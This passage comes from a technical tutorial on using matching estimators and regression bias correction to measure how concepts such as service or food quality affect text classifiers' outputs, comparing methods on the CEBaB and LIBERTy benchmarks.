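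A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't guarantee that matches are close in the directions that affect the classifier. Suppose ten directions vary freely but the classifier responds to only four. Distance in the embedding counts all ten, so even the gap in the four relevant directions shrinks only like N^(−1/10). Matching on those four alone would give N^(−1/4), but the analyst would have to know which four they are. If the analyst left out a direction that affects the classifier, matched texts could differ along it without the difference being measured.

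### Counting reviews with the same labels

Concept labels such as positive, negative and unmentioned are discrete, so a match can agree with the original exactly. Abadie and Imbens note that a finite number of such covariates doesn't affect the convergence rate, because the analyst can match separately within each combination of labels. But in a small sample, some combinations may contain no candidates.

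Suppose an analyst estimates the effect of service and wants matches with the same labels for food, ambiance and noise. If each of these three concepts has three values, there are 27 possible combinations of labels. Service also has three values, which brings the total to 81. A collection of 730 reviews would have an average of about nine reviews per combination.

Real reviews would not spread out so evenly. In this invented example, the 243 bad-service reviews have the following labels, independently of one another:

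| Concept | Positive | Negative | Unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Ambiance | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Noise | 5% | 15% | 80% |

The largest cell contains reviews that are negative about food and don't mention ambiance or noise. It holds 24% of the reviews, or about 58. The cell for reviews that are positive about all three holds 0.4%, or about one review, and has a 38% chance of being empty. Good-service reviews may well fall in that cell often, because well-run restaurants do several things well. The analyst may therefore often need matches from the cell with the fewest candidates.

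Each additional concept with three values triples the number of cells, so a fourth concept would leave an average of three reviews per cell, and a fifth would leave one.

Requiring labels to match exactly also makes it harder to match on anything else. If the analyst searches within a cell for the nearest review on four continuous covariates, the N in N^(−1/k) is the number of candidates in that cell. With nine candidates instead of 243, the nearest one is typically about 2.3 times as far away, assuming the covariates have the same distribution in every cell. Requiring the same food label therefore removes one difference but can increase differences in length and style.

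### One match or several

Averaging over several matches reduces the noise from wording but uses more distant matches. The formulas of Abadie and Imbens show how much the distance grows with the number of matches when the candidate set is large. The distances below are root mean squares, and the last column applies to the effect on texts that have the concept.

| Number of covariates | Distance to the tenth match, relative to the first | Expected bias with ten matches, relative to one |
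|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 22 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

With one covariate, the nearest candidate is very close, so the tenth-nearest is much farther away by comparison. With ten covariates, even the nearest candidate is far away, and the tenth-nearest isn't much farther. Using extra matches therefore increases the bias by a smaller proportion when there are many covariates, but the bias is already large.

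The first few extra matches give most of the reduction in noise. For one covariate, Abadie and Imbens show that the variance with a single match is less than 50% above the lowest any estimator can reach in large samples under the same assumptions, and with five matches it is less than 10% above. In an average over thousands of reviews, the wording noise is small anyway, so adding matches mostly adds bias. Extra matches help more when explaining the score of a single review, because there are no other reviews to average over.

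There is no agreed rule for choosing the number of matches. Hui and Chan (2026), in *Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, recommend starting with one match and then using the leftover candidates. With 100 good-service reviews and 1,000 candidates, one match each leaves at least 900 candidates unused. Hui and Chan assign each of these to the nearest good-service review, then average the outputs of all the candidates matched to each review. They prove that this lowers the variance and that the bias keeps the same N^(−1/k) bound. But some of the leftover candidates are far from every good-service review, and the basic method gives them the same weight as a review's other matches.

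Another approach is to increase the number of matches as the sample grows. Lin and Han (2024), in *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators*, describe conditions under which the variance of the bias-corrected estimate then reaches the lowest possible value. They also prove that the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the sample many times, becomes valid. With a fixed number of matches, the bootstrap gives the wrong variance, so its interval for a one-match estimate is unreliable.

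In simulations from *Matched Triple-Differences* (2026), a paper on a related method in econometrics, increasing the number of matches with the sample size gave smaller standard errors than using a single match. The simulations used 5,000 units and only two covariates, and the bias matters more as the number of covariates rises. Abadie and Imbens had warned in 2002 that increasing the number of matches with the sample size could make the bias worse, and the uncorrected estimates in their job-training data depended heavily on the number chosen. Their warning is compatible with Lin and Han's result, which requires a regression correction that removes the bias. Without that correction, using a small number of matches is safer. For text classifiers, the tradeoff between bias and precision can be measured directly, as Gat and colleagues did by varying the number of matches.

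### Dropping texts without a close match

An analyst can also set a maximum distance, called a caliper, and drop every text with no candidate within it. The remaining matches are closer, so the bias usually falls, but the average covers only the texts that had a close match.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 good-service reviews have a close match, and that the classifier responds less to service in these than in the other 300:

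| Reviews | Share | True effect | Matching bias | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match | 70% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Without a close match | 30% | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| All | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Without a caliper, the estimate is 0.24, which is 0.04 too high. With one, it is 0.18, which is 0.01 above the true effect on the 700 remaining reviews but 0.02 below the effect on all 1,000. The 0.02 error comes from dropping reviews rather than from poor matches, so tightening the caliper won't remove it. Tightening could make it worse, because the remaining texts may become less typical.

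The dropped texts are often the ones an auditor cares about, such as unusually enthusiastic reviews or job applications with rare combinations of experience. A report of an estimate that uses a caliper should therefore give the share of texts dropped and describe how they differ from the rest. For a classifier, that description can include its outputs on the dropped texts, which the analyst already has. If the dropped reviews average 4.8 stars and the others 4.1, the estimate leaves out part of the scale where the classifier may respond differently.

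Viel also sets a maximum distance, but if a text has no candidate within it, Viel keeps the text in the average and enters zero for the missing output. This works in the proof because such texts become rare as the sample grows. In a fixed collection of reviews, however, zero would be an implausible value for a star rating.

Some texts have no close match but lie between candidates. If a 100-word review has one candidate of 60 words and another of 140, for example, an analyst could interpolate between their outputs. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) treats this as a second, weaker kind of overlap, in which every text lies within the region spanned by the other group's texts. This weaker overlap is also hard to achieve with even a moderate number of covariates.

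### Overlap with many covariates

Calipers remove many texts when overlap is poor, and overlap gets worse as the analyst adds covariates. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that adding covariates leaves fewer possible confounders unmeasured but also makes the treatment easier to predict. If 98% of the reviews with certain covariate values report good service, there is only one candidate match for every 49 of them.

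Small differences between the groups add up across covariates. Suppose two equally large groups have uncorrelated, normally distributed covariates, and their means differ by 0.2 standard deviations on every covariate. The best possible predictor then identifies the group correctly 62% of the time with ten covariates and 99.7% of the time with 768, even though no single covariate separates the groups any better.

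D'Amour and colleagues study strict overlap, the condition that the probability of treatment given the covariates stays between η and 1 − η. They prove that no predictor using those covariates can then have an accuracy above 1 − η. If a predictor correctly identifies whether service was good in 95% of new reviews, strict overlap can't hold with η = 0.1. A lower accuracy doesn't prove that it holds, since a better predictor may exist or the reviews without comparable candidates may be only a small part of the collection.

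Their main theorem limits how far apart the two groups can be. If the groups are equally large, η = 0.1, and the covariates are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the average difference in covariate means can be at most about 2.67/√p, where p is the number of covariates. That is 0.84 for ten covariates and 0.10 for 768. The differences of 0.2 across 768 covariates in the example above exceed this limit. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that strict overlap requires many covariates to be nearly balanced on average before any matching, which is a demanding requirement for observational data.

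Strong correlation among the covariates relaxes the limit. If a few underlying factors account for most of the variation in an embedding, the limit need not shrink as the number of coordinates grows. A low intrinsic dimension can therefore both bring candidates closer and let the groups differ without losing overlap.

Strict overlap is a stronger condition than matching needs. It fails even for a single normally distributed covariate whose mean differs between the groups, because the probability of treatment approaches 0 or 1 in the tails. Viel instead places a condition on the ratio of the covariates' density among the texts to be matched to their density among the candidates. This ratio may grow without limit in the tails if the texts to be matched are rare enough there. But when the condition fails badly enough, no estimator can reach the usual N^(−1/2) rate, no matter how smooth the outcome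 regression is.

D'Amour and colleagues also describe a case in which having many covariates is harmless. If the probability of treatment depends on the covariates only through some summary of them, overlap in the summary guarantees overlap in the full set. For example, the 768 coordinates of an embedding would be harmless if they predicted good service only through the quality of the food, and good and bad service both occurred at every level of food quality. However, an embedding of the whole review also captures the quality of the service, which is the target concept.

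## What texts are matched on, and the error each choice leaves

An analyst looking for a match for a bad-service review can compare reviews by their concept labels, their predicted probability of good service, or their embeddings. Each choice leaves different properties unmatched. Researchers have measured the resulting errors on two benchmarks, CEBaB (2022) and LIBERTy (January 2026). Results on the two benchmarks lead to opposite conclusions about one kind of embedding.

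### How CEBaB measures error

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to make the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or unmentioned, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text, and the majority label matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edits. Each of the four concepts has three values and therefore six possible changes, which makes 24 changes in all. The reference effect of a change is the difference in the classifier's output between the edited review and the original.

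Gat and colleagues used this benchmark in 2023 to compare ways of matching. Their candidates were about 730 reviews, from which each method chose a replacement for the human edit. They explained five classifiers: DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, and two Llama 2 chat models, which they only prompted. They measured the error in three ways:

- The Euclidean error is the length of the difference between the estimated and the reference effect.
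- The cosine error compares only their directions. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions and 2 for opposite ones.
- The size error is the difference between their lengths, whatever their directions.

Suppose the reference effect on three class probabilities is (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3), which has length 0.37. An estimate of (−0.1, −0.05, +0.15) has the right direction but half the length. Its cosine error is 0, and its Euclidean and size errors are both 0.19. An estimate of (+0.2, +0.1, −0.3) has a size error of 0 even though every change has the wrong sign. Its cosine error is 2 and its Euclidean error is 0.75.

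The table gives averages over the five classifiers and 24 changes. The first three columns are for a single match, and the last two average the three kinds of error.

| Matched on | Euclidean | Cosine | Size | All three, one match | All three, ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random match) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity score | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
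| Predicted concept labels | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| General sentence embedding | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Embedding tuned to the star rating | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive embedding | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The errors in this table are for individual reviews. If matching makes the estimate too high for one review and too low for another, both errors count, although they would cancel in the average effect. A method with no matching bias could therefore still have a large error here.

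### Concept labels

Gat and colleagues match on concept labels. For each review, they pick at random among the reviews with the required service label and the same predicted labels for food, ambiance and noise as the original. If there are none, they leave the review unmatched. Matched reviews can still differ in the dish, the price, the length, and whether the food was good or superb, because the labels don't record these. Wrong labels add further differences.

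Gat and colleagues assume a causal graph in which style and length are independent of the concepts, so mismatches in style or length add only noise in a large sample. They point out that a small candidate set can still be unbalanced by chance. For example, if the classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be negative, and the few reviews in a cell happen to be long, the estimate will be too low for every review matched to that cell.

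Abraham and colleagues included this simple method as a baseline in the first CEBaB tests, and most of the more elaborate explanation methods did not beat it. Lemberger and Saillenfest later tested concept matching with their own predictors and classifier. Their Euclidean error was 0.81, the same as Gat and colleagues found for BERT, but their cosine error was higher, at 0.83 instead of 0.58. Their classifier was a linear model on top of BERT, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

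Lemberger and Saillenfest also tried constructing the missing embedding instead of looking for a real text. They kept the part of a review's embedding that doesn't linearly predict the concept and used a regression to fill in the rest for the new concept value. This lowered the Euclidean error to 0.71 and the size error from 0.49 to 0.41. The cosine error was slightly higher, at 0.87.

Labels don't distinguish a review that barely praises the food from one that raves about it, so Toker and colleagues also match on the predictor's probabilities. They join the probabilities for all the concepts into one vector and look for the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. This separates a review with a 55% probability of good food from one with 95%. It also means a near match is always available, even when no candidate has exactly the right labels. On LIBERTy the gain over labels was small,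 with an average error of 0.44 instead of 0.45. A probability can be low because the praise is faint or because the wording makes the predictor uncertain, and these two cases need different matches.

### Propensity scores

Propensity score matching did worse than picking candidates at random, probably because Gat and colleagues predicted the concept from the full text. The full text contains the target concept, so the predicted probabilities of the two groups hardly overlap. For a bad-service review with a 0.02 probability of good service, the nearest match is the good-service review with the lowest probability, which may contain very faint praise or have a wrong label. The same few odd reviews would serve as matches again and again.

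An analyst could avoid this by predicting service only from the other concepts. But even a correct propensity score only makes the groups alike on average. Two reviews can both have a probability of 0.6, one because of its good food and the other because of its pleasant room. Matching such reviews is good enough for estimating an average effect over many reviews, but it is a poor way to explain a single review's score.

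### General embeddings

A general embedding encodes a review's dish, wording and length along with its concepts. It puts two reviews of a lobster dinner close together even if one diner loved the lobster and the other sent it back. The matches are alike in subject and style but can differ in the concepts that affect the rating. Concept matching produces matches that are alike in those concepts but can differ in subject and style. The two methods have almost the same average error on CEBaB (0.59 and 0.58).

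On LIBERTy, matching on general embeddings did somewhat worse than matching on concept labels, with an error of 0.49 for a sentence embedding and 0.51 for a DeBERTa model without task training. LIBERTy's texts are more than 300 words long and include invented hobbies and anecdotes, so an embedding may match two texts about nurses because both nurses play the violin.

### The contrastive embedding

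Gat and colleagues trained an embedding to rank candidates by how well they would replace the counterfactual text. They train one for each target concept. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and a change to good service, the training uses four sets of texts:

1. Counterfactuals, in which a language model has changed the service and kept the rest.
2. Valid matches, which are real reviews with the right label for every concept.
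3. Wrong edits, such as "Excellent lobster and rude waiter", where the model has removed the decor instead of changing the service.
4. Invalid matches, which are real reviews that differ in the other concepts.

The training pushes the embedding to rank the sets in this order. For any two sets, let A be the one that should be closer to the review x and B the other. The loss is

L(x, A, B) = −log [S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))]

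where S(A) is the sum of exp(similarity / 0.1) over the texts in A, and S(B) is the same sum for B. Suppose each set has one text. If the text in A has a similarity of 0.8 to the review and the text in B has 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities are the other way round, it is 2.13. The total loss adds up six such terms, one for each pair of sets.

The embedding has to rank valid matches above wrong edits. Wrong edits have the wrong concept values but share nearly all their words with the original review, so an embedding that favors shared wording would select them.

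To find out which sets matter, Gat and colleagues retrained the embedding without some of them. They tested each version on three candidate sets: the ordinary reviews, the same reviews plus the human-written counterfactuals, and the same reviews plus wrong edits. These are the Euclidean errors:

| Training | Ordinary reviews | With true counterfactuals | With wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
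| Without counterfactuals | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Without valid matches | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Without wrong edits | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Real reviews only | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

On ordinary reviews, leaving sets out made almost no difference. The version trained only on real reviews had an error of 0.66, compared with 0.76 for the general sentence embedding. Most of the improvement on ordinary reviews therefore seems to come from training on concept labels, and an analyst could get it without generated texts. The labels don't have to come from people, since the error stayed at 0.65 when a language model predicted them.

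The average of the three errors fell from 0.52 to 0.09 when the true counterfactuals were among the candidates. This suggests that the embedding can identify the right text when it is available, and that most of the error without the true counterfactuals comes from a lack of good candidates. But this is an easy test, because an edited review shares most of its words with the original. It is weaker evidence of how well the embedding chooses between two ordinary reviews that each differ from the original in several ways.

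Gat and colleagues ran a second test on tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. GPT-4 had rewritten many of them to sound like, for example, a teenager, a professor or a farmer. The classifiers predicted each tweet's stance, and matches had to come from tweets on a different subject. The contrastive embedding again did best among the matching methods, but only slightly, with an average error of 0.59 compared with 0.62 for general embeddings and 0.66 for random matches. Its cosine errors were between 0.71 and 0.84, so its estimates often pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to the effect being estimated.

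### What averaging over ten matches reveals

Using ten random matches gives an average error of 0.54, compared with 0.58 for one match on concept labels and 0.52 for one contrastive match. Using ten matches doesn't make each one more similar to the original text. It reduces the error by averaging out differences in their wording, so a large part of the error with one match is noise.

The Euclidean errors for random matching give a rough idea of how much is left once the noise is gone. They fall from 0.89 with one match to 0.72 with ten. Treat these averages as root mean squares, and split the squared error into a fixed part F and a noise part V that shrinks in proportion to the number of matches:

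0.89² = F + V

0.72² = F + V/10

This gives F = 0.49 and V = 0.30. With unlimited random matches, the error would still be about 0.70.

That remainder has two sources. The first is matching bias. Good-service reviews tend to describe better food, so their average output differs from what the bad-service reviews would have scored with good service. The second is variation among individual reviews. If a review praises the food highly, its match should too, and the average over all good-service reviews is too low. These individual errors cancel in an average effect, but the benchmark's scores don't separate them from the bias.

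Better matching lowers both the noise and the fixed part of the error. The contrastive embedding's lead over random matching shrinks by nearly half, from 0.14 with one match to 0.08 when both methods average over ten.

Adding more matches eventually increases the error. For DistilBERT, the contrastive embedding's error falls until about 20 matches and then rises, and by 100 matches it is back where it was with one. The other methods' errors rise more gradually after their lowest point, because their fiftieth match is not much worse than their first. This part of the test used only changes with more than 250 candidates. If every candidate is used as a match, all the methods give the same estimate.

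Using several matches lowers the average of the three errors for every method, which supports Gat and colleagues' conclusion that it improves them all, but it does not lower every size error. With the contrastive embedding, the size error rose from 0.39 to 0.41 for BERT and from 0.37 to 0.38 for RoBERTa. A likely reason is that the average of ten outputs is less extreme than the output on one text. If a classifier gives a single review a 95% probability of five stars, the average over ten similar reviews will usually be lower, which makes the estimated effect too small.

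### LIBERTy

A human editor's version of a review may differ from what the reviewer would have written after a different experience. Toker and colleagues avoid this by writing the rules that produce the texts. LIBERTy has three datasets, in which a classifier predicts workplace violence from job interviews with nurses, predicts a disease from medical forum posts, and rates job applicants from their personal statements. GPT-4o wrote each text from a list of concept values, an invented persona and a template.

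In the nurse dataset, for example, the rule for the department is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number between 0 and 3. Men have the value 1 and women 0, and African American nurses have the value 0 for race. A result of 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. Suppose the noise for an African American man is 0.7. His result is 1.6, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. To find the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise and changes only the gender. The result is now 1.1, and the nurse works in intensive care. GPT-4o then writes the interview again with both changes, using the same persona and template.

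Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts and found 94% of the assigned concept values in it, but only 85% in the personal statements. They rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written them if the concept had been different.

Toker and colleagues used the average of three matches to explain five classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5, and only prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. They report the average of the same three errors and a score for order-faithfulness, which is how often the estimates put the effects of two concept changes on the same text in the right order, compared with about half the time for guessing.

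| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding tuned to the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| General sentence embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Label-tuned matching has a smaller lead when the task is to rank concepts by their average effect over a whole dataset. It orders 84% of concept pairs correctly, compared with 82% for matching on concept probabilities and 77% for matching on concept labels. Errors for individual texts partly cancel in these averages. An auditor who only needs the ranking can match on concept probabilities with little loss of accuracy, and can then see which properties the matched texts share.

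### The conflict over label-tuned embeddings

A label-tuned embedding comes from a model trained to predict the same label as the classifier, such as the star rating. Matching on this embedding was the best method on LIBERTy but no better than random matching on CEBaB.

Matching on the predicted label has an obvious danger. Take the invented classifier from earlier:

output = 0.30 + 0.20 × service + 0.25 × food + 0.0005 × words

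A model outputs 0.54 for an 80-word review with good service and bad food. For bad-service reviews of the same length, it outputs 0.34 when the food is bad and 0.59 when the food is good. The bad-food review is the right match and gives the true effect of 0.20. But a method that matches on the output would choose the good-food review, because its output is closer to 0.54, and estimate an effect of −0.05. This pulls the estimate towards zero because the method selects a text whose other differences offset the change in service.

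The CEBaB errors partly fit this explanation. The label-tuned embedding has a Euclidean error of 0.75, as low as concept matching, but a cosine error of 0.73, the highest of all the methods. Estimates that are too small and point in inaccurate directions would produce this pattern. Its size errors are also high for the fine-tuned classifiers, whose predictions should resemble the matcher's own. For BERT, the size error is 0.59, compared with 0.45 for concept matching. For the larger Llama 2 model, however, it is lower than for concept matching, at 0.39 compared with 0.49.

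This is an inference, because the published errors don't show whether the estimates were too small or too large. The estimates also can't all have been close to zero, because the average Euclidean error (0.75) and the average size error (0.49) would then be nearly equal. For an estimate of zero, both errors equal the length of the reference effect.

A "no effect" baseline, which estimates zero for every text, would make the test easier, but none of the four papers reports one. The random explainer used by Abraham and colleagues and by Lemberger and Saillenfest subtracts one random list of probabilities from another, so it usually estimates a sizeable effect rather than zero.

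For LIBERTy, the baseline error of reporting no effect can be approximated from how far each concept moves each classifier, which Toker and colleagues report as the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. All three datasets have three classes, and the changes add up to zero, so the length of an effect is between 0.61 and 0.71 times this sum. For DeBERTa the sum averages 0.58, which gives an average length of 0.36 to 0.41. This length is both the Euclidean error and the size error of reporting no effect. A zero effect has no direction, so the calculation below gives it a cosine error of 1, the value for an unrelated direction.

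| Explained classifier | No effect (calculated) | Label-tuned embedding | Concept probabilities | General sentence embedding | Generated counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.57–0.61 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.60–0.64 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53–0.56 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

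The calculated column is approximate, partly because it weights each concept equally, while the published errors weight each change of value equally. Even so, some of the other results look much weaker when compared with it. For GPT-4o, matching on concept probabilities or on a general embedding is hardly better than reporting that no concept has any effect, and using generated counterfactuals is slightly worse than reporting no effect.

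For DeBERTa, label-tuned matching has an average error of 0.16 in the table, which is too low for a method that merely estimates effects close to zero. Such estimates would have Euclidean and size errors of at least 0.36 each, and so an average error of at least 0.24, even if their directions were perfect. Many of the estimates must therefore have roughly the right size as well as the right direction. For the other four classifiers, the errors are too large to rule out some shrinkage towards zero.

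The matcher on LIBERTy is a DeBERTa model, and its advantage is largest when the classifier is also DeBERTa. Compared with matching on concept probabilities, it lowers the error by 0.18 for DeBERTa but by only 0.04 for GPT-4o. Two DeBERTa models trained on the same task probably rely on similar properties of the text, so texts that are close for one will be close for the other. Someone explaining a commercial model they can't inspect can expect results more like those for GPT-4o.

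The texts may also contribute to the conflict. LIBERTy's interviews mention nearly every concept explicitly, so a tuned embedding can represent the nurse's gender, age and department separately. For a short restaurant review that leaves one or two concepts unmentioned, the tuned embedding may capture little except how positive the review is. Good food can then stand in for good service, as in the invented example. Researchers could test this by comparing the average lengths of the estimated and reference effects on each benchmark.

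### Direct estimates and total references

The LIBERTy comparison puts concept matching at a disadvantage. Toker and colleagues require a match to have the same labels for all the other concepts, or for all but one if there is no perfect match. Their matches therefore estimate direct effects, while their reference effects are total effects, in which mediators such as the nurse's department can change. CEBaB doesn't have this problem, because its editors changed one concept and kept the others the same.

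The rules of the nurse dataset show how much this can matter. The risk of violence increases by 0.5 for men and by another 0.5 for each step up in department, and it falls by 0.2 for each step up in licence or seniority. Ignoring rounding, being a man also raises the department by 0.5, the licence by 0.3 and the seniority by 0.19. The total effect of gender on the risk is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.65

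The direct effect is 0.5. If a classifier has learned this rule exactly, perfect matches on all the other concepts will still give an estimate 23% below the reference. In the applicant dataset, gender affects the true rating only through other concepts such as education and work experience, so the same method could correctly find no direct effect there and still get a bad score.

This mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason for the label-tuned embedding's lead, because general embeddings don't hold the mediators fixed either, and they did worse than concept matching.

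An analyst who wants the total effect can match on the confounders alone. Under the rules that generate the nurse dataset, gender is independent of race and age, so it has no confounders, and comparing random men and women would give its total effect on average. Gender and race do confound the effect of the department. Real data rarely come with such rules, so the analyst has to argue for each concept's role.

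### Matching compared with generated counterfactuals

On CEBaB, generated counterfactuals had average errors between 0.28 and 0.32 with one text each, compared with 0.52 for the contrastive embedding. A small T5 model that Gat and colleagues trained on pairs of reviews and human edits did best. ChatGPT did almost as well with three examples in its prompt, at 0.30.

On LIBERTy the order is reversed. Toker and colleagues attribute this to how people made the CEBaB references. Human editors and language models both make small edits to the original text, so their results are similar. A LIBERTy counterfactual follows the dataset's own rules, which the editing model isn't given. For example, the model could not infer from the interview that a particular nurse would have worked in intensive care as a woman.

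Other differences between the benchmarks also favour matching on LIBERTy. GPT-4o wrote both the candidates and the reference texts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the generated counterfactuals, so the candidates are closer to the references in style. GPT-4o also wrote each reference text afresh instead of editing the original, and the new wording can change the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the concept. An edit that leaves the rest of the text alone will not reproduce those changes.

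The prompt also matters, but not enough to reverse the result. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the applicant dataset and chose the one they describe as best, which fixes the confounders and names the mediators. In their results, that prompt has an error of 0.57, while a prompt that lists all the concepts has a lower error, 0.54, and better order-faithfulness. They describe this second prompt as holding every other concept fixed, but its printed wording allows causally linked concepts to change.

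Generated texts did especially badly on the medical posts, where their order-faithfulness was 0.36 on average and 0.10 for Llama 3.1, below the 0.5 that guessing would give. Either many of the compared effects were tied, which the score may count as wrong, or the generated texts often moved the classifier's output in the wrong direction. Generation had the lowest error in one case, for GPT-4o on the applicant dataset, with 0.43 compared with 0.50 for label-tuned matching.

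In both benchmarks, the method that performed best uses texts that resemble the reference texts. Generation is the better choice for estimating how a classifier would react if only the gender in an application were changed, which is the kind of effect CEBaB's references measure. How the classifier's scores would differ if the applicant had lived as a different gender is a total effect, and estimating it requires texts in which the mediators have changed too.

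These tests all used language models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be better at working out which other concepts should change, so an auditor who can use generation should test it on a few dozen texts before relying on the LIBERTy ranking.

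## Correcting matched differences by regression

Matched texts usually still differ in food, length or style, whatever the analyst matches on. If the analyst has measured such a difference, a regression correction can remove its effect without a closer match. The analyst estimates how the classifier's output changes with food and length, then subtracts the part of each difference in output between matched texts that food and length account for.

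The statistician Donald Rubin combined matching with regression adjustment in 1973, and Dana Quade developed a similar method in 1982. These early versions used each comparison unit at most once and adjusted for the covariates linearly. In 2002, Abadie and Imbens extended the method to allow reused comparison units and nonlinear outcome regressions. In the journal version, *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2011), they prove that the correction makes the estimate root-N consistent: its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so using four times as many texts halves the error. Matching without the correction doesn't generally achieve this.

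### The procedure

To estimate the effect of good service on good-service reviews:

1. Match each good-service review x to a bad-service review m, as before.
2. Fit the outcome regression μ̂₀ to bad-service reviews only. It predicts the classifier's output from covariates such as food and length.
3. Use it to predict the output at the covariates of x and at the covariates of m.
4. Subtract the gap between these two predictions from the matched difference, and average over all pairs.

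For one pair, the result is

[f(x) − f(m)] − [μ̂₀(x) − μ̂₀(m)]

The regression uses only bad-service reviews because the error comes from comparing two bad-service texts, the match and the missing counterfactual. So it doesn't matter whether the effect of service varies from review to review. To estimate the effect on all texts, the analyst also needs a regression on good-service reviews to correct the matches for bad-service reviews.

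The invented classifier from earlier adds 0.20 for good service, 0.25 for good food and 0.0005 per word. It returns 0.79 for an 80-word review with good service and good food, and 0.36 for the matched review, which has bad service, bad food and 120 words. The matched difference is 0.43, more than twice the true effect of service. Among bad-service reviews, a correct regression predicts 0.59 for good food and 80 words, and 0.36 for bad food and 120 words. Subtracting this 0.23 gap from the matched difference gives the true effect, 0.20.

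The good-service texts in that example described good food 20 percentage points more often than their matches and were 40 words shorter on average. The predicted gap is 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.0005 × 40 = 0.03, and subtracting it lowers the estimate from 0.23 to the true 0.20.

The correction can also help explain the score of a single review. It removes the errors due to food and length from each pair, so they no longer have to cancel in an average. With a real classifier, errors due to wording differences that the covariates don't capture would remain.

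### Leaving out a covariate

If the analyst never labelled food, the regression can adjust only for length. If the fitted slope equals the true slope of 0.0005 per word, the estimate rises to 0.25, the same as when the analyst found matches of equal length but left the difference in food.

A regression that omits food gives the true length slope only if food and length are unrelated among the bad-service reviews. If diners write more when the food is bad, the length slope also includes some of the effect of food. For example, suppose the probability of good food falls by half a percentage point with each extra word. The fitted slope is then 0.0005 − 0.25 × 0.005 = −0.00075 per word. For matches that are 40 words longer, the predicted gap is 0.03, which equals the bias.

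| Covariates in the regression | Predicted gap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 0.23 |
| Food and length | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Length only, unrelated to food | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| Length only, longer reviews have worse food | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The last row has the right answer because food changes with length at the same rate among the bad-service reviews as it does between texts and their matches. An analyst can't count on this, but it explains why a regression with a meaningless length slope can still give a good correction, and why the slope alone doesn't show how the classifier responds to length.

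### What the theorem guarantees

After the correction, the expected error for one pair is

[μ₀(x) − μ₀(m)] − [μ̂₀(x) − μ̂₀(m)]

where μ₀ is the true outcome regression. This is small if the two texts have similar covariates, and also if the regression is accurate. Suppose the analyst estimates the length slope as 0.0004 instead of 0.0005. For matches that differ by 40 words, the resulting error is 0.004. If the analyst skipped matching and adjusted for a 200-word difference between the two groups, the same wrong slope would cause an error of 0.02.

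In their working paper, Abadie and Imbens prove that the difference between the true and the estimated bias shrinks faster than 1/√N. The corrected estimate is then approximately normal around the true effect in large samples. Its variance is the same as if the exact bias of the uncorrected estimate were known, so the correction does not reduce precision in the limit. The N^(−1/k) bound on the uncorrected bias, which made matching on many covariates unattractive, no longer determines the estimate's accuracy.

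The theorem keeps most of the assumptions behind that bound, including overlap and no unmeasured differences that affect the output. It adds three conditions:

- Each covariate has its own bounded range, and every combination of values within those ranges can occur.
- The outcome regression has derivatives of every order, and they don't grow too quickly.
- The analyst fits a polynomial whose number of terms grows with the sample, but more slowly than N to the power 2/(3k + 4k²), where k is the number of covariates.

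Text data can easily violate these conditions. Many embedding models scale every text's vector to the same length, which puts the texts on a sphere, so not every combination of coordinates can occur. BERT processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Text beyond that limit has no effect, so the average output may bend sharply at 512 tokens and have no derivative there.

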